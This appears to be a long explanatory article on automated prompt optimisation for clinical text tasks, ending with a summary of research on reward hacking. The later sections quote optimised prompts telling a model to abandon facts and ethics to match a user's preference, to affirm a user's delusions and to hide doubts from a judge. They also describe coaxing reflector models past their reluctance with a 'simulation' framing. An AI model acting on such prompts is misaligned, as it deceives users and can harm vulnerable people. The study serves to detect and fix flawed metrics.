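| Patients with a concern | 330 | 50 |
| Found | 205 | 31 |
| Missed | 125 | 19 |
| False alarms | 13 | 19 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

CLAI writes that when the system flags a concern, "clinicians can trust it". That is fair at 33% prevalence, where 94% of flags are right, but at 5% prevalence nearly four flags in ten are false. The specificity estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on one or two false alarms among about 67 people. If there was one, the 95% confidence interval reaches down to 92%, which at 5% prevalence would mean 76 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 19.

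Lidia Moura, the neurologist who co-led the study, calls the system a "big cast-net screening tool" in TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, but it misses many cases and raises few false alarms, the opposite of what that description suggests. On the preprint's validation patients, the one-line seed prompt missed 3 cases and raised 29 false alarms, while the expert-driven prompt missed 10 and raised 2. The seed prompt is the better choice for those patients if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, a miss would have to be about 37 times as bad, because there would be many more healthy people to flag by mistake. Setting both targets at 0.8 doesn't account for that difference.

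### Why sensitivity fell

A change in prevalence alone does not explain the fall in sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.62, although CLAI attributes it to "prevalence shift", the move from a balanced set of patients to one with fewer cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. The model reads one note at a time under a fixed prompt and has no information about how many other patients are ill, so adding healthy patients changes precision and F1 but not its answers about the ill ones.

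*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that sensitivity often falls, and specificity rises, when a test moves to a population with less disease. This happens because, where disease is rarer, a larger share of the people who have it tend to be near the diagnostic borderline, where tests make most of their errors. In one of the paper's simulations, sensitivity varied by 30% as prevalence changed.

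It is less clear why the cases would differ here. Both sets came from the same hospital group and the same three years, and the preprint describes the division as random. The exact 50:50 balance in the refinement set suggests that the team selected those patients by label, but including more cases would not by itself make them more obvious.

The patients did differ in how many notes they had, with an average of 22 for refinement patients and 11 for validation patients in the preprint. A patient counted as positive if the model answered yes to any note, so the model missed a patient only if it failed on every note. Suppose that each note gives the same independent chance of detection. If the chance of failing on all 22 notes is 9%, the chance of failing on all 11 is the square root of 0.09, or 30%. Sensitivity then drops from 0.91 to 0.70 with no change in the prompt or in the severity of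 the cases. This would account for most of the fall in sensitivity, provided the published study kept the same rule.

Notes about one patient are not independent, so the calculation is crude. It can be checked against the preprint's three main prompts:

| Prompt | Sensitivity, refinement | Expected with half the notes | Sensitivity, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 46/49 = 0.94 | 0.75 | 30/33 = 0.91 |
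| Expert-driven | 41/47 = 0.87 | 0.64 | 23/33 = 0.70 |
| Agents' | 37/44 = 0.84 | 0.60 | 19/31 = 0.61 |

The calculation works well for the agents' prompt and tolerably for the expert-driven one, but not for the seed prompt, which barely got worse. The specificity results fit better. Fewer notes also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, and the seed prompt's specificity rose from 0.20 to 0.56.

The seed prompt's sensitivity changed little on new patients, which suggests that the other two prompts were overfitted, as Singh suspected of GEPA's arithmetic prompts. The team had adjusted both to the errors on the refinement patients, and both lost much more sensitivity on new ones. In the published study, the agents' F1 fell by 0.18 and the expert-driven prompt's by perhaps 0.06, as one would expect if the agents had fitted their patients more closely. However, the new cases could also have been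 harder. The seed prompt's sensitivity might not show this, because a prompt that flags nearly everybody will catch borderline cases as well as obvious ones.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though with 33 cases the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 0.62 runs from about 0.45 to 0.76. To help separate the other causes, the team could run a simple experiment in which they retest the final prompt on the refinement patients with a random half of their notes removed. If sensitivity dropped to about 0.7, the number of notes would be the main cause.

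Finding the cause of the low sensitivity matters because each possible cause has a different remedy. CLAI proposes adjusting the threshold, recalibrating for prevalence and penalising misses more heavily. Penalising misses could help, but adjusting the threshold requires a numerical score, and the specialist gives only a yes or no. Recalibrating for a lower prevalence normally makes a classifier flag fewer patients, which would lower sensitivity further. If the cause is overfitting, the remedy is more labelled patients. If it is the number of notes, the hospital needs a rule for patients who have few.

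### Re-examining the misses

The team also checked whether the misses were real errors. Fierce Healthcare reports that independent experts sided with the system on 7 of the 16 apparent false negatives in the validation data (44%). According to Live Science, the reviewers did not know whether a classification had come from the clinicians or the AI, which is a good precaution.

The count of 16 is hard to square with the other figures. A sensitivity of 0.62 among 33 cases means 12 or 13 misses, and 16 misses would require 42 cases. The effect on sensitivity is the same either way. If 44% of the misses were not cases at all, then

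new sensitivity = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.56) = 0.74.

So even if the reviewers were right every time, the prompt still missed about one true case in four.

That correction could raise the system's sensitivity but not lower it. The published accounts describe a review of disagreements and mention no review of the patients on whom the system and the clinicians agreed. Both could have been wrong about some of those patients. If the experts had found a concern in just 3 of the roughly 66 patients whom both had cleared, sensitivity would have fallen back to 0.67. In its guidance, the FDA calls reviewing only the disagreements "discrepant resolution" and advises against using it to revise a test's scores. The agency says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from the disputed results alone, and that reviewers must also check at least some of the agreements against a reliable standard.

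Mass General Brigham's press release, *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, reports a higher figure, with the expert supporting the AI in 58% of all disagreements. This can't refer to the validation patients alone, because with 16 misses and at most two false alarms, the system could have been right in no more than 9 of 18 disagreements. The 58% presumably includes disagreements over the refinement patients, whose labels the agents had used to write the prompt.

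It is also unclear what the experts were agreeing with. The clinicians who made the labels had the complete medical record, while the system had only the notes. Hossein Estiri, who leads the research group, told Live Science that the system often did not flag a patient when the notes described no symptoms, even if a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. That may be a reasonable reading of the notes, but it is the wrong result for screening if the patient has the condition. CLAI suggests that the system sometimes detected patterns that human reviewers had missed, but in these cases the reviewers had reported a concern and the system had not.

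The disputed labels affect the optimiser because, if some rest on information outside the notes, the sensitivity improver will search the notes for evidence that isn't there and may invent a rule to explain those labels, as the engineer did with the twelfth Reddit post. It would be more useful for experts to review a sample of labels before optimisation than to review the errors afterwards.

### The loop on rarer symptoms

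The group has released its program as Pythia, a free tool that other hospitals can use on their own data. In Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, several of the same researchers tested it on three symptoms in 400 notes, half for development and half for validation. The seed prompt was just the name of the symptom, and the model was the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Pythia ran for seven rounds. A simple program that flagged any note containing a word from an expert-made list provided the comparison. The F1 scores on the validation notes were:

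| Symptom | Prevalence | First round | Seventh round | Guiding agent | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

More optimisation made every prompt worse. For brain fog, one round would tighten the prompt and lose true cases, the next would loosen it too far, and sensitivity swung between 0 and 1. In two rounds the prompt found no cases at all, yet its accuracy was 95% or more. Cagan and colleagues write that the damage grew as cases became rarer. This is true of the swings in sensitivity but not of the final scores, which fell more for shortness of breath than for chest pain, the rarer symptom.

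Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent monitored the results and redirected the system when they stopped improving. On brain fog, this produced the method's best development score, 0.47, but a validation score of zero. In the second, a selector picked the prompt with the best development score after all seven rounds. This worked better, and they conclude that selecting a prompt afterwards is safer than guiding the system during the rounds. But the selector chose the first round's prompt for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final prompts.

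The paper's headline result is a 331% improvement over the word list on brain fog. The word list had flagged every note, and its F1 of 0.058 implies that the validation set contained six true cases. Six cases are too few to rank prompts reliably, and the second round's prompt would have scored 0.44. No one compared Pythia with a prompt written by a clinician, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could replace one.

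### How autonomous the system was

Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that the system was "completely autonomous" and much cheaper without a human. There is a good case for calling it autonomous, because the agents did nearly all the extra work of improving the prompt. Once the loop began, they read the errors, explained them and rewrote the prompt, which had previously taken a neurologist several rounds. The labels and the clinical guideline already existed, and the expert-driven method needed the same labels to measure its errors. According to TechTarget, the expert-driven method was hard to scale and gave inconsistent results. The agents came within about 10% of its performance using a model that can run on a good laptop, with no patient data leaving the hospital.

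The press release makes the weaker claim that the system needs no human intervention or prompting after deployment, which is true of any finished prompt, including the neurologist's.

People still supplied a good deal:

- Clinicians reviewed the charts of 200 patients to produce the labels.
- An earlier study provided the written guideline for recognising cognitive concerns, which the agents consulted when revising the prompt.
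- The researchers wrote the seed prompt and each agent's instructions, and decided that misses and false alarms should go to separate agents.
- They set the performance targets and the stopping rule.
- They repaired the loop. In the preprint's first round, one of the summarisers had the guideline, and specificity fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The researchers gave it to the specificity improver instead, and the next prompt reached 1.00.
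- Independent experts re-examined the disputed cases.

The repair is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim of autonomy, because specificity jumped after people decided where to add human knowledge. The agents explained errors and reworded prompts, two of the tasks in a prompt project that need judgement, while people handled the others.

People also remain responsible for release and monitoring. The system is not in clinical use. Estiri told TechTarget that it is "not a finished product" and that humans must make the decisions. The researchers want each hospital to validate, recalibrate and monitor it. Karin Verspoor, a health-technology researcher at RMIT University who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the results may not carry over to hospitals that write their notes differently.

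Estiri agrees that each health system must adapt the tool to its own patients, which weakens the argument that the agents save experts' time. The Boston team already had its labels, but a new hospital has to produce its own. Reviewing 200 full charts almost certainly takes clinicians longer than commenting on a sample of errors over four rounds of revision, and the agents spare them only the commenting.

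## Finding errors in clinical notes

The Boston agents had labels showing which patients had a cognitive concern, but not which of a patient's notes contained the evidence. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, gave GEPA much more precise labels. The task was to decide whether a medical note contains an error, and for each faulty training note the reflector received the wrong sentence and its correction. With GPT-5, a model from 2025, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Two doctors had scored 71.6% and 79.6% on the same task.

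### Exam questions and hospital notes

The notes came from MEDEC (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with two parts. Annotators with medical backgrounds made the larger part, MS, by turning medical board exam questions into short narratives, each containing either the right answer or a wrong one. One of the shortest describes a patient with high activity of a certain enzyme and gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria, when the correct answer is gout.

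The other part, UW, consists of 488 real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Four medical students inserted an error into half of them. In both parts, each faulty text has exactly one error, in the diagnosis, management, treatment, choice of drug or organism causing an infection.

Myles and colleagues used 2,189 MS texts for training and 574 for validation, then tested the prompts on another 597 MS texts and 328 UW notes. They gave GEPA no UW notes during optimisation, so the UW scores show whether a prompt learned from exam-style texts also works on hospital notes.

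### A strong reflector for a local model

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending notes to a commercial model, so many want one that runs on their own computers. Such models are usually weaker, but with GEPA a strong reflector, such as GPT-5, can write the prompt for a weaker task model. Once the reflector has written a good prompt, the hospital needs only that prompt and its local model.

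Myles and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the reflector for itself and for six open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried each Qwen3 model as the reflector for itself and for every smaller one, for a total of 28 pairings. On the validation texts, the best reflector was usually GPT-5 or the task model itself.

Running the model locally keeps patients' notes inside the hospital once the system is in use, but the reflector has to read the training examples during optimisation. That did no harm here because the MS texts are public, but a hospital that optimised a prompt on its own notes would send them to the reflector's provider. It could avoid this by using a local reflector, or by optimising on public texts if the resulting prompt also worked on its own notes.

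Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, tested small, locally run models on dental notes. Each model wrote, checked and revised its own prompts for extracting 19 kinds of information. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, reached an F1 of 0.78 on 1,000 held-out notes. Most of the improvement came from short human-written descriptions of each kind of information and from examples that dentists had labelled. Showing the models their own errors added little, and with the 7-billion-parameter version F1 fell from 0.740 to 0.723.

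### Accuracy before and after optimisation

The table shows accuracy with the benchmark's standard prompt and with GEPA's. The last row gives the accuracy of flagging every note.

| | MS, 597 texts | UW, 328 notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.720 → 0.816 | 0.576 → 0.729 | 0.669 → 0.785 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.602 → 0.700 | 0.534 → 0.671 | 0.578 → 0.690 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.635 → 0.673 | 0.553 → 0.701 | 0.606 → 0.683 |
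| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.615 | 0.537 → 0.659 | 0.568 → 0.631 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.552 → 0.642 | 0.530 → 0.576 | 0.544 → 0.619 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.548 → 0.521 | 0.522 → 0.503 | 0.539 → 0.515 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.511 → 0.521 | 0.518 → 0.500 | 0.513 → 0.514 |
| Doctor 1 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.689 | 0.772 | 0.716 |
| Flagging every note | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

With an optimised prompt, Qwen3-32B performed about as well as GPT-5 did with the standard prompt, which is useful for a hospital that can't use GPT-5. Most models gained more on the UW notes than on the MS texts, so the optimised prompts must contain something more general than the answers to exam questions.

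The two smallest models gained nothing from optimisation. With its optimised prompt, Qwen3-0.6B scored the same as it would have by flagging every note, and Qwen3-1.7B came within one note of that score. Myles and colleagues suggest that very small models are more prone to over-specialised prompts. It seems just as likely that these two can't do the task at all, since neither was much better than guessing before optimisation.

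With 328 notes, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score of 72.9% on UW runs from about 68% to 78%. Its gain of 15 points, or about 50 notes, is too large to be due to chance. But the interval includes both doctors' scores, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 is worse than the doctors on hospital notes or equally good.

The doctors' scores are even less certain, because they labelled only 569 of the 925 test notes. The published accuracies are consistent with Doctor 1 labelling 255 notes, 79 of them from UW, and Doctor 2 labelling 310, 101 of them from UW. With 79 notes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. GPT-5 beats Doctor 2 overall, but only because it does better on the exam-style texts, and it may have seen the original exam questions in training.

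Changing the model could matter as much as changing the prompt. In Ben Abacha and colleagues' tests on the UW notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 75.0% with the standard prompt, slightly higher than GPT-5 after optimisation. Myles and colleagues measured 71.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with the standard prompt, and did not try GEPA on either Claude model. On the MS texts, optimised GPT-5 scored far higher than both.

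They call their overall result the state of the art on MEDEC, but their comparison doesn't establish this because it omits the winner of a 2024 competition on the same data. It does include another entry from that competition, which scored 73.7%. *WangLab at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (2024) describes the winning system, which also used automatically optimised prompts and came first in all three subtasks, including error detection.

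### Fewer false alarms, slightly more misses

Under the standard prompt, the models flagged far too much. Qwen3-32B raised a false alarm on 76.2% of the correct MS texts, or 218 of 286. Given its accuracy of 60.2%, it must have caught about 291 of the 311 faulty ones, a sensitivity of about 94%. After optimisation, false alarms fell substantially for both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, while missed errors rose slightly. (In one passage on the feedback, Myles and colleagues call a missed error a "false positive", but their results use the usual meaning.)

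Even so, many false alarms remained. If Qwen3-32B's sensitivity fell to 90%, its new accuracy of 70.0% would mean it still flagged about half of the correct texts.

The change in behaviour matches the text of the new prompts. The standard prompt has no instruction about how sure the model should be before flagging a sentence. GEPA's best prompt for GPT-5 includes instructions to be conservative, to correct only what is clearly wrong and to accept reasonable variations in practice. It also includes a warning against treating formatting faults as errors, such as "mm" and "Hg" appearing on separate lines.

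Some of the gain could come from this caution alone. Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell two classes apart from its readiness to flag. Its measure of ability is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For Qwen3-32B under the standard prompt, d′ was about 1.52 − 0.71 = 0.81. If the numbers of faulty and correct texts are equal, the highest accuracy that a model can reach by changing only its readiness to flag is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is 66%. Accuracy actually rose from 60% to 70%, so greater caution could explain a little over half of the gain. The calculation assumes that evidence of error varies equally in both groups, so it is only approximate, but it suggests that the model also became better at recognising errors.

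In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models with two prompts, one neutral and one that told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. They scored the models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence. A model succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Under either prompt, at least 13 of the 15 models scored below 25%. The cautious wording raised some pair scores and lowered others, by up to 12.8 points. Seven models went from flagging too much to flagging too little on at least one dataset.

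In their tests, Qwen3-32B got 22.6% of the MS pairs right, and GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, got 42.3%. The models often cited the faulty sentence as evidence but also flagged the correct version of the note, so the main difficulty was judging the sentence rather than finding it. Myles and colleagues don't report pair scores, which would show how much of GEPA's gain came from better judgement.

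The balance between missed errors and false alarms also matters because real notes contain fewer errors than the benchmark. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious, which suggests a rate of roughly 8% for serious errors. If GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity on hospital notes were both 73%, then among 1,000 notes it would find 58 of 80 errors and raise about 248 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

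GEPA's shift towards caution is therefore a sensible direction for everyday use. But it resulted from maximising accuracy on data in which half the texts contained errors, and nobody had decided how many false alarms a clinician can tolerate.

### How medical knowledge entered the prompt

From the faulty sentences and their corrections, the reflector could infer what medical knowledge the model had lacked and write it into the prompt.

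GPT-5's prompt contains three pieces of clinical guidance. The first is that infection of the heart's tricuspid valve is most commonly due to *Staphylococcus aureus*, and not *Staphylococcus epidermidis* unless a device or artificial material is involved. The second is that painful urination with no visible organisms on a Gram stain suggests chlamydia in a sexually active patient. The third is that two tests can both be reasonable after a penetrating injury to a blood vessel.

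Exam writers supplied the right answers, and annotators checked them, excluded ambiguous questions and placed the answers in the narratives. GEPA could use 2,189 texts prepared this way. It automated the selection and wording of lessons, but medically trained people had already decided what counted as an error and what the text should have said. A hospital repeating the process on its own notes would need clinicians to find and correct real errors, which is much more work than marking whether each note contains an error.

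The three pieces of guidance cover a tiny part of medicine, so they can't account for much of the gain on the UW notes. The general rules about caution probably did more, but Myles and colleagues didn't test the parts of the prompt separately.

A clinician reviewing the prompt for real use would also remove the statement that a text contains either no errors or exactly one, and the instruction not to "invent additional errors". GEPA kept both from the standard prompt because every text in MEDEC contains at most one error. A real note can contain two, and a model that followed the prompt would report only one of them, but no score on this benchmark could reveal the problem.

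### An untuned baseline

Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote the standard prompt to compare many models on equal terms. It explains the task and the output format in one paragraph. No clinician had adjusted it to the models' errors, so Myles and colleagues measured GEPA's gain over an untuned prompt rather than over an expert's best effort. They acknowledge that a more descriptive starting prompt might have changed the results.

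A person could easily have noticed that the models flagged three-quarters of the correct texts, and might have added an instruction to be cautious. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a system whose prompt for checking radiology reports asks the model to comment "very cautiously, suggesting only essential improvements". Zhang and Beheshti's results show that such an instruction does not always help, but a prompt that included one would have been a fairer baseline.

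### Inserted errors and natural errors

The UW notes are real clinical notes with artificial errors inserted. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could find it by comparing those parts. A real error may not contradict the rest of the note, for example when a doctor copies an outdated dose from an old record. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that artificial errors may lack the complexity of real ones, which often depend on context.

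MEDEC also has no errors of omission, such as an allergy that nobody wrote down, because its annotators created errors by replacing one statement with another. All its notes are in English. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that models often missed errors that required them to connect several sentences, such as a treatment plan that conflicted with earlier laboratory results, and that they had more trouble with long notes. The errors that are hardest for models to detect may be more common in practice than in short exam narratives.

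Some of the labels are also doubtful. *MExAS* (2026), a test of AI search systems, reused 531 of the MS texts and removed 48 because they referred to a missing figure from the original exam question. Without the figure, nobody can reliably judge whether the answer is wrong. If the training set contains a similar share of such texts, the reflector has been reading corrections that the text alone can't justify.

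These limits affect the scores both before and after optimisation, so the finding that GEPA improved performance on MEDEC still stands. But they make it hard to predict how many natural errors the optimised prompt would catch.

### Clinicians editing optimised prompts

Myles and colleagues suggest that clinicians could review the prompts before use, but they did not have any do so. Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, tried this on a different task, writing sections of a clinical note from a doctor-patient conversation. Their optimiser revised the prompt much as ProTeGi does, by comparing the model's summaries with reference summaries, and used five training examples for each of 14 sections. One licensed physician and two people without medical training also revised the starting prompt by hand, and all three later edited the optimiser's prompts.

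With GPT-4 as both task model and optimiser, the scores out of 100 were:

| Prompt | Word overlap with reference | Medical concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic starting prompt | 25.0 | 33.1 |
| Revised by the physician | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| Revised by non-experts | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| Optimised | 30.0 | 35.3 |
| Optimised, then edited by the physician | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| Optimised, then edited by non-experts | 28.3 | 32.7 |

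The physician's medical knowledge did not help much in writing a prompt from scratch, at least by these measures. It helped more in editing, where the non-experts lost some of the medical content that the physician kept. The physician also compared 100 pairs of summaries, preferring the edited prompts' summaries in 75 cases and the optimiser's own in 22, with no preference in 3. However, the physician was judging the results of their own edits, no one else rated the pairs, and the models are now very old.

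The word-overlap scores also exaggerate the optimiser's advantage. Three sections (allergies, medications and the patient's main complaint) account for 87% of its total gain, and six of the 14 sections got worse. Yao and colleagues explain that the optimiser tended to add format rules, such as writing "None" when a conversation contained no information. The physician often removed these rules, which lowered the overlap with the reference summaries.

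This removal may have improved safety, although Yao and colleagues describe it as a matter of preference. A doctor who later reads "None" under allergies will conclude that the patient has no allergies, when perhaps nobody asked. Unlike the metric, a physician reading the prompt could distinguish those two situations.

In *Ran Score* (2026), radiologists also guided changes to a prompt, this one for extracting findings from chest X-ray reports. The output agreed more consistently with their own readings after the team added examples of what to count and what to leave out. The team developed and scored the prompt on the same 300 reports, so the agreement may be lower on new ones. As with the physician's edits, the comparison doesn't show whether an expert can improve a strong optimised prompt on cases that neither the expert nor the optimiser has seen.

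## When the score rewards the wrong behaviour

The physician who deleted the "None" rules from an optimised prompt lowered the prompt's score but may have made it safer. An optimiser working on the same metric would probably have restored the rules, because it keeps whatever raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises through behaviour the designers did not want. GEPA's style rules on gpt-6 came close to reward hacking. The over-strict instruction on entrapment was clinically false but could still have passed a comparison on F1.

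In both cases, a person could find the problem by reading the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) argue in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that this is an underrated advantage of optimising prompts instead of training models. To test this, they built three tasks with known flaws in the scoring, ran GEPA on them, and checked whether the resulting prompts openly described how to exploit the flaws.

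### Three tasks with flawed scoring

GEPA optimised for the proxy reward, which contains the flaw. Biddulph and Carroll separately measured the true reward, which they would have been happy to maximise. They count behaviour as reward hacking if it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, and the reflector was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the run.

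One task used multiple-choice exam questions. On half of them, a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the metric rewarded that answer; on the rest, it rewarded the right one. Separate runs used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion, a black square next to one option, and a fake piece of grading code that accepted only one letter. Real data can contain hints by accident. If a billing code at the top of a hospital note gives away the label, a prompt that relies on the code will score well and then fail on notes that nobody has coded yet.

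In another task, simulated users asked about delusional or far-fetched ideas. Each message came with summaries of past conversations, one of which revealed whether the user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. In one example, a 19-year-old believed that the same black car was watching from every street corner, and had earlier promised to follow an AI's budget plan without consulting anyone else. The metric rewarded agreeing with the beliefs of trusting users like this one, but for sceptical users it rewarded offering a more realistic explanation and suggesting they talk to a human. The true reward applied the criteria for sceptical users to everyone. The task imitates what can happen when a company trains a chatbot on user approval.

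The last task was a word game. The model had to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase, such as "fast food", and then list as many reasons as possible why its links might be invalid. A language model judged the chain after reading the whole response, including the self-criticism, so a model that honestly pointed out weak links risked a lower score. The true reward used one judge that saw the chain without the commentary and another that gave credit only for genuine self-criticism.

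### What the evolved prompts told the model

The table shows the prompt with the highest proxy reward for each task and kind of hint. The hacking rate is the share of test cases in which the model exploited the flaw, counting only cases where it could have done so.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint: model's supposed earlier answer | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
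| Hint: fake grading code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Hint: answer in metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Hint: user's opinion | 0.87 | 0.38 | 96% |
| Hint: supposedly leaked answer | 0.90 | 0.38 | 94% |
| Hint: black square | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Half of the exam questions carry a wrong hint, so a prompt that always follows hints can't get a true reward above 0.5. Anyone who saw only the proxy reward would think such a prompt worked very well.

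The prompts spell out the wrong behaviour. The one for users' opinions tells the model to look for any sign of a preferred answer and then to "abandon facts, logic, and ethics to support this option". The one for word chains includes a template that marks every link as "Valid", and it forbids the model from expressing doubt about its own answer.

The prompt for delusional ideas tells the model to classify users as believers or sceptics by how they have treated AI advice. With believers, the model must confirm the idea, cite fields such as quantum physics, and never offer a psychological explanation. With sceptics, it must explain that there is no credible evidence for the idea and recommend a doctor or therapist. That recommendation matches one of the metric's criteria, so GEPA had again reconstructed part of a marking scheme.

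However, all eight prompts came from runs in which the researchers had asked for hacks. The reflectors seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, probably because of their safety training, so Biddulph and Carroll added a paragraph explaining that the task was a simulation, that nobody would be harmed, and that any hack would help them repair the metric. An ordinary optimisation run includes no such request, so its prompts may exploit the metric less often or describe the exploit less plainly. A further analysis suggests that prompts from runs without the request were still easier to monitor than the reasoning of trained models.

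Before optimising a clinical prompt, a team could run GEPA once with this paragraph just to find flaws in the metric, then fix them and discard the resulting prompt. In the word game, for example, the fix would be to hide the commentary from the judge.

### Removing the unwanted instructions

A team that knows its score is flawed but can't fix it, for instance because the score comes from users' ratings, can edit the prompt instead. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation. In their experiments, they used a language model in place of a human editor and told it which hack to remove. On average, hacking and proxy reward fell, while true reward rose. They show the size of these changes only in a graph.

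In one example, a prompt for the fake grading code told the model to choose whatever the code accepts and to write the answer in a particular format. Editing removed the first instruction but kept the format rule. The format rule is a real gain, since a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, but it doesn't make the model better at answering exam questions.

For delusional ideas, the editing model deleted the half of the prompt meant for believers and applied the half meant for sceptics to everyone. The resulting prompt tells the model to compassionately reject "metaphysical, spiritual, paranoid, or existential questions" and point out that there is no scientific evidence. This is much safer than encouraging a delusion, but a psychiatrist or a chaplain would probably object to treating a question about prayer like a belief in implanted listening devices. When a bad instruction is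 removed, somebody also has to check whether the remaining ones now apply to people they were never meant for.

### Why a prompt is easier to inspect than weights

GEPA changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, so a reviewer can find the sentence responsible for any new behaviour and delete it. Reinforcement learning spreads what the model learns over billions of weights, which nobody can read in this way.

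The usual way to look for reward hacking in a trained model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Each chain of thought covers only one input, so a strategy the model uses only in rare situations may not appear until one of them occurs. A model also doesn't have to write down a decision it can make without reasoning. Even if a reviewer finds a bad strategy, they can't use the chain of thought to remove it.

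Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, using the same small model and the same flawed scores for both. A judge looked for a description of the hack in GEPA's prompts and in the trained models' chains of thought. The judges used in these measurements agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the chains of thought did in all three tasks. The trained models rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

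Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that their tasks favour prompts, because they chose hacks that need no reasoning. They expect no such advantage for complicated hacks, such as those in programming tasks, which a model usually has to plan in writing. Both methods were also less reliable when hacking was infrequent, which is a more serious limit for safety-critical work. Some of the infrequent cases were probably accidental errors that no instruction had caused. But a prompt that leads to a dangerous answer in one case out of fifty would also count as infrequent hacking, and reading the prompt may not reveal the problem.

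Behaviour does not always come from the prompt. In an early version of the word game, the request for self-criticism was weaker, and the model rarely criticised itself regardless of the prompt. GEPA did not need to add an instruction against self-criticism, so the prompts showed no sign of the misbehaviour. Reading a prompt can reveal what the optimiser added, but not faults the model already had.

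### Using a trained model as a teacher

In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the proxy reward that reinforcement learning achieved. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that GEPA explores less well because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. However, reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA.

To narrow the gap, they used the trained model as a teacher. For each training example, they gave the reflector both models' answers and scores and had it write instructions meant to make the task model behave like the teacher. This significantly raised the final score in at least one task. Adding the teacher's chain of thought never helped and seemed to lower the score in the word game. The method could therefore work with a teacher whose reasoning is unreadable or missing.

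Imitating a teacher model can also be a way to understand it. A hospital with a fine-tuned model could use GEPA to write a prompt that imitates it, then read the prompt as an approximate description of what the model learned. But two different strategies can produce similar scores, and the description omits anything the prompt fails to reproduce. An online commenter suggested repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether the prompts agree, and studying what the prompts leave out with tools that examine a model's internal activity. One author replied that they wanted to try both, but were unsure how the second would work.

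### Shortening a prompt before review

Optimised prompts often contain instructions that make no difference to the score, and these make it harder to find the ones that matter. Biddulph and Carroll remove them in four steps:

1. A language model divides the prompt into segments.
2. It proposes a set of segments to delete.
3. The program tests the shorter prompt and shows the model the results of all earlier proposals.
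4. After many rounds, it returns every version that no other version beats on both length and score.

The word-game prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its proxy reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. The prompt for delusional ideas shrank from 3,537 characters to 1,927, and its reward fell by 0.07. The six prompts for hinted questions became 49% to 72% shorter, and their rewards fell by 0.03 to 0.08. Every shortened prompt kept the hacking instruction, which is the desired result when the purpose is to find out what raises the score.

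Shortening a prompt this way makes it easier to read, but using the shortened version is risky. These shortened prompts were allowed to lose up to a tenth of their proxy reward, and a clinical prompt could lose every rule about a rare emergency within that limit. If a team shortens the prompt only for its reviewers, they approve a different text from the one the model receives.

### Prompts that demand more than the task

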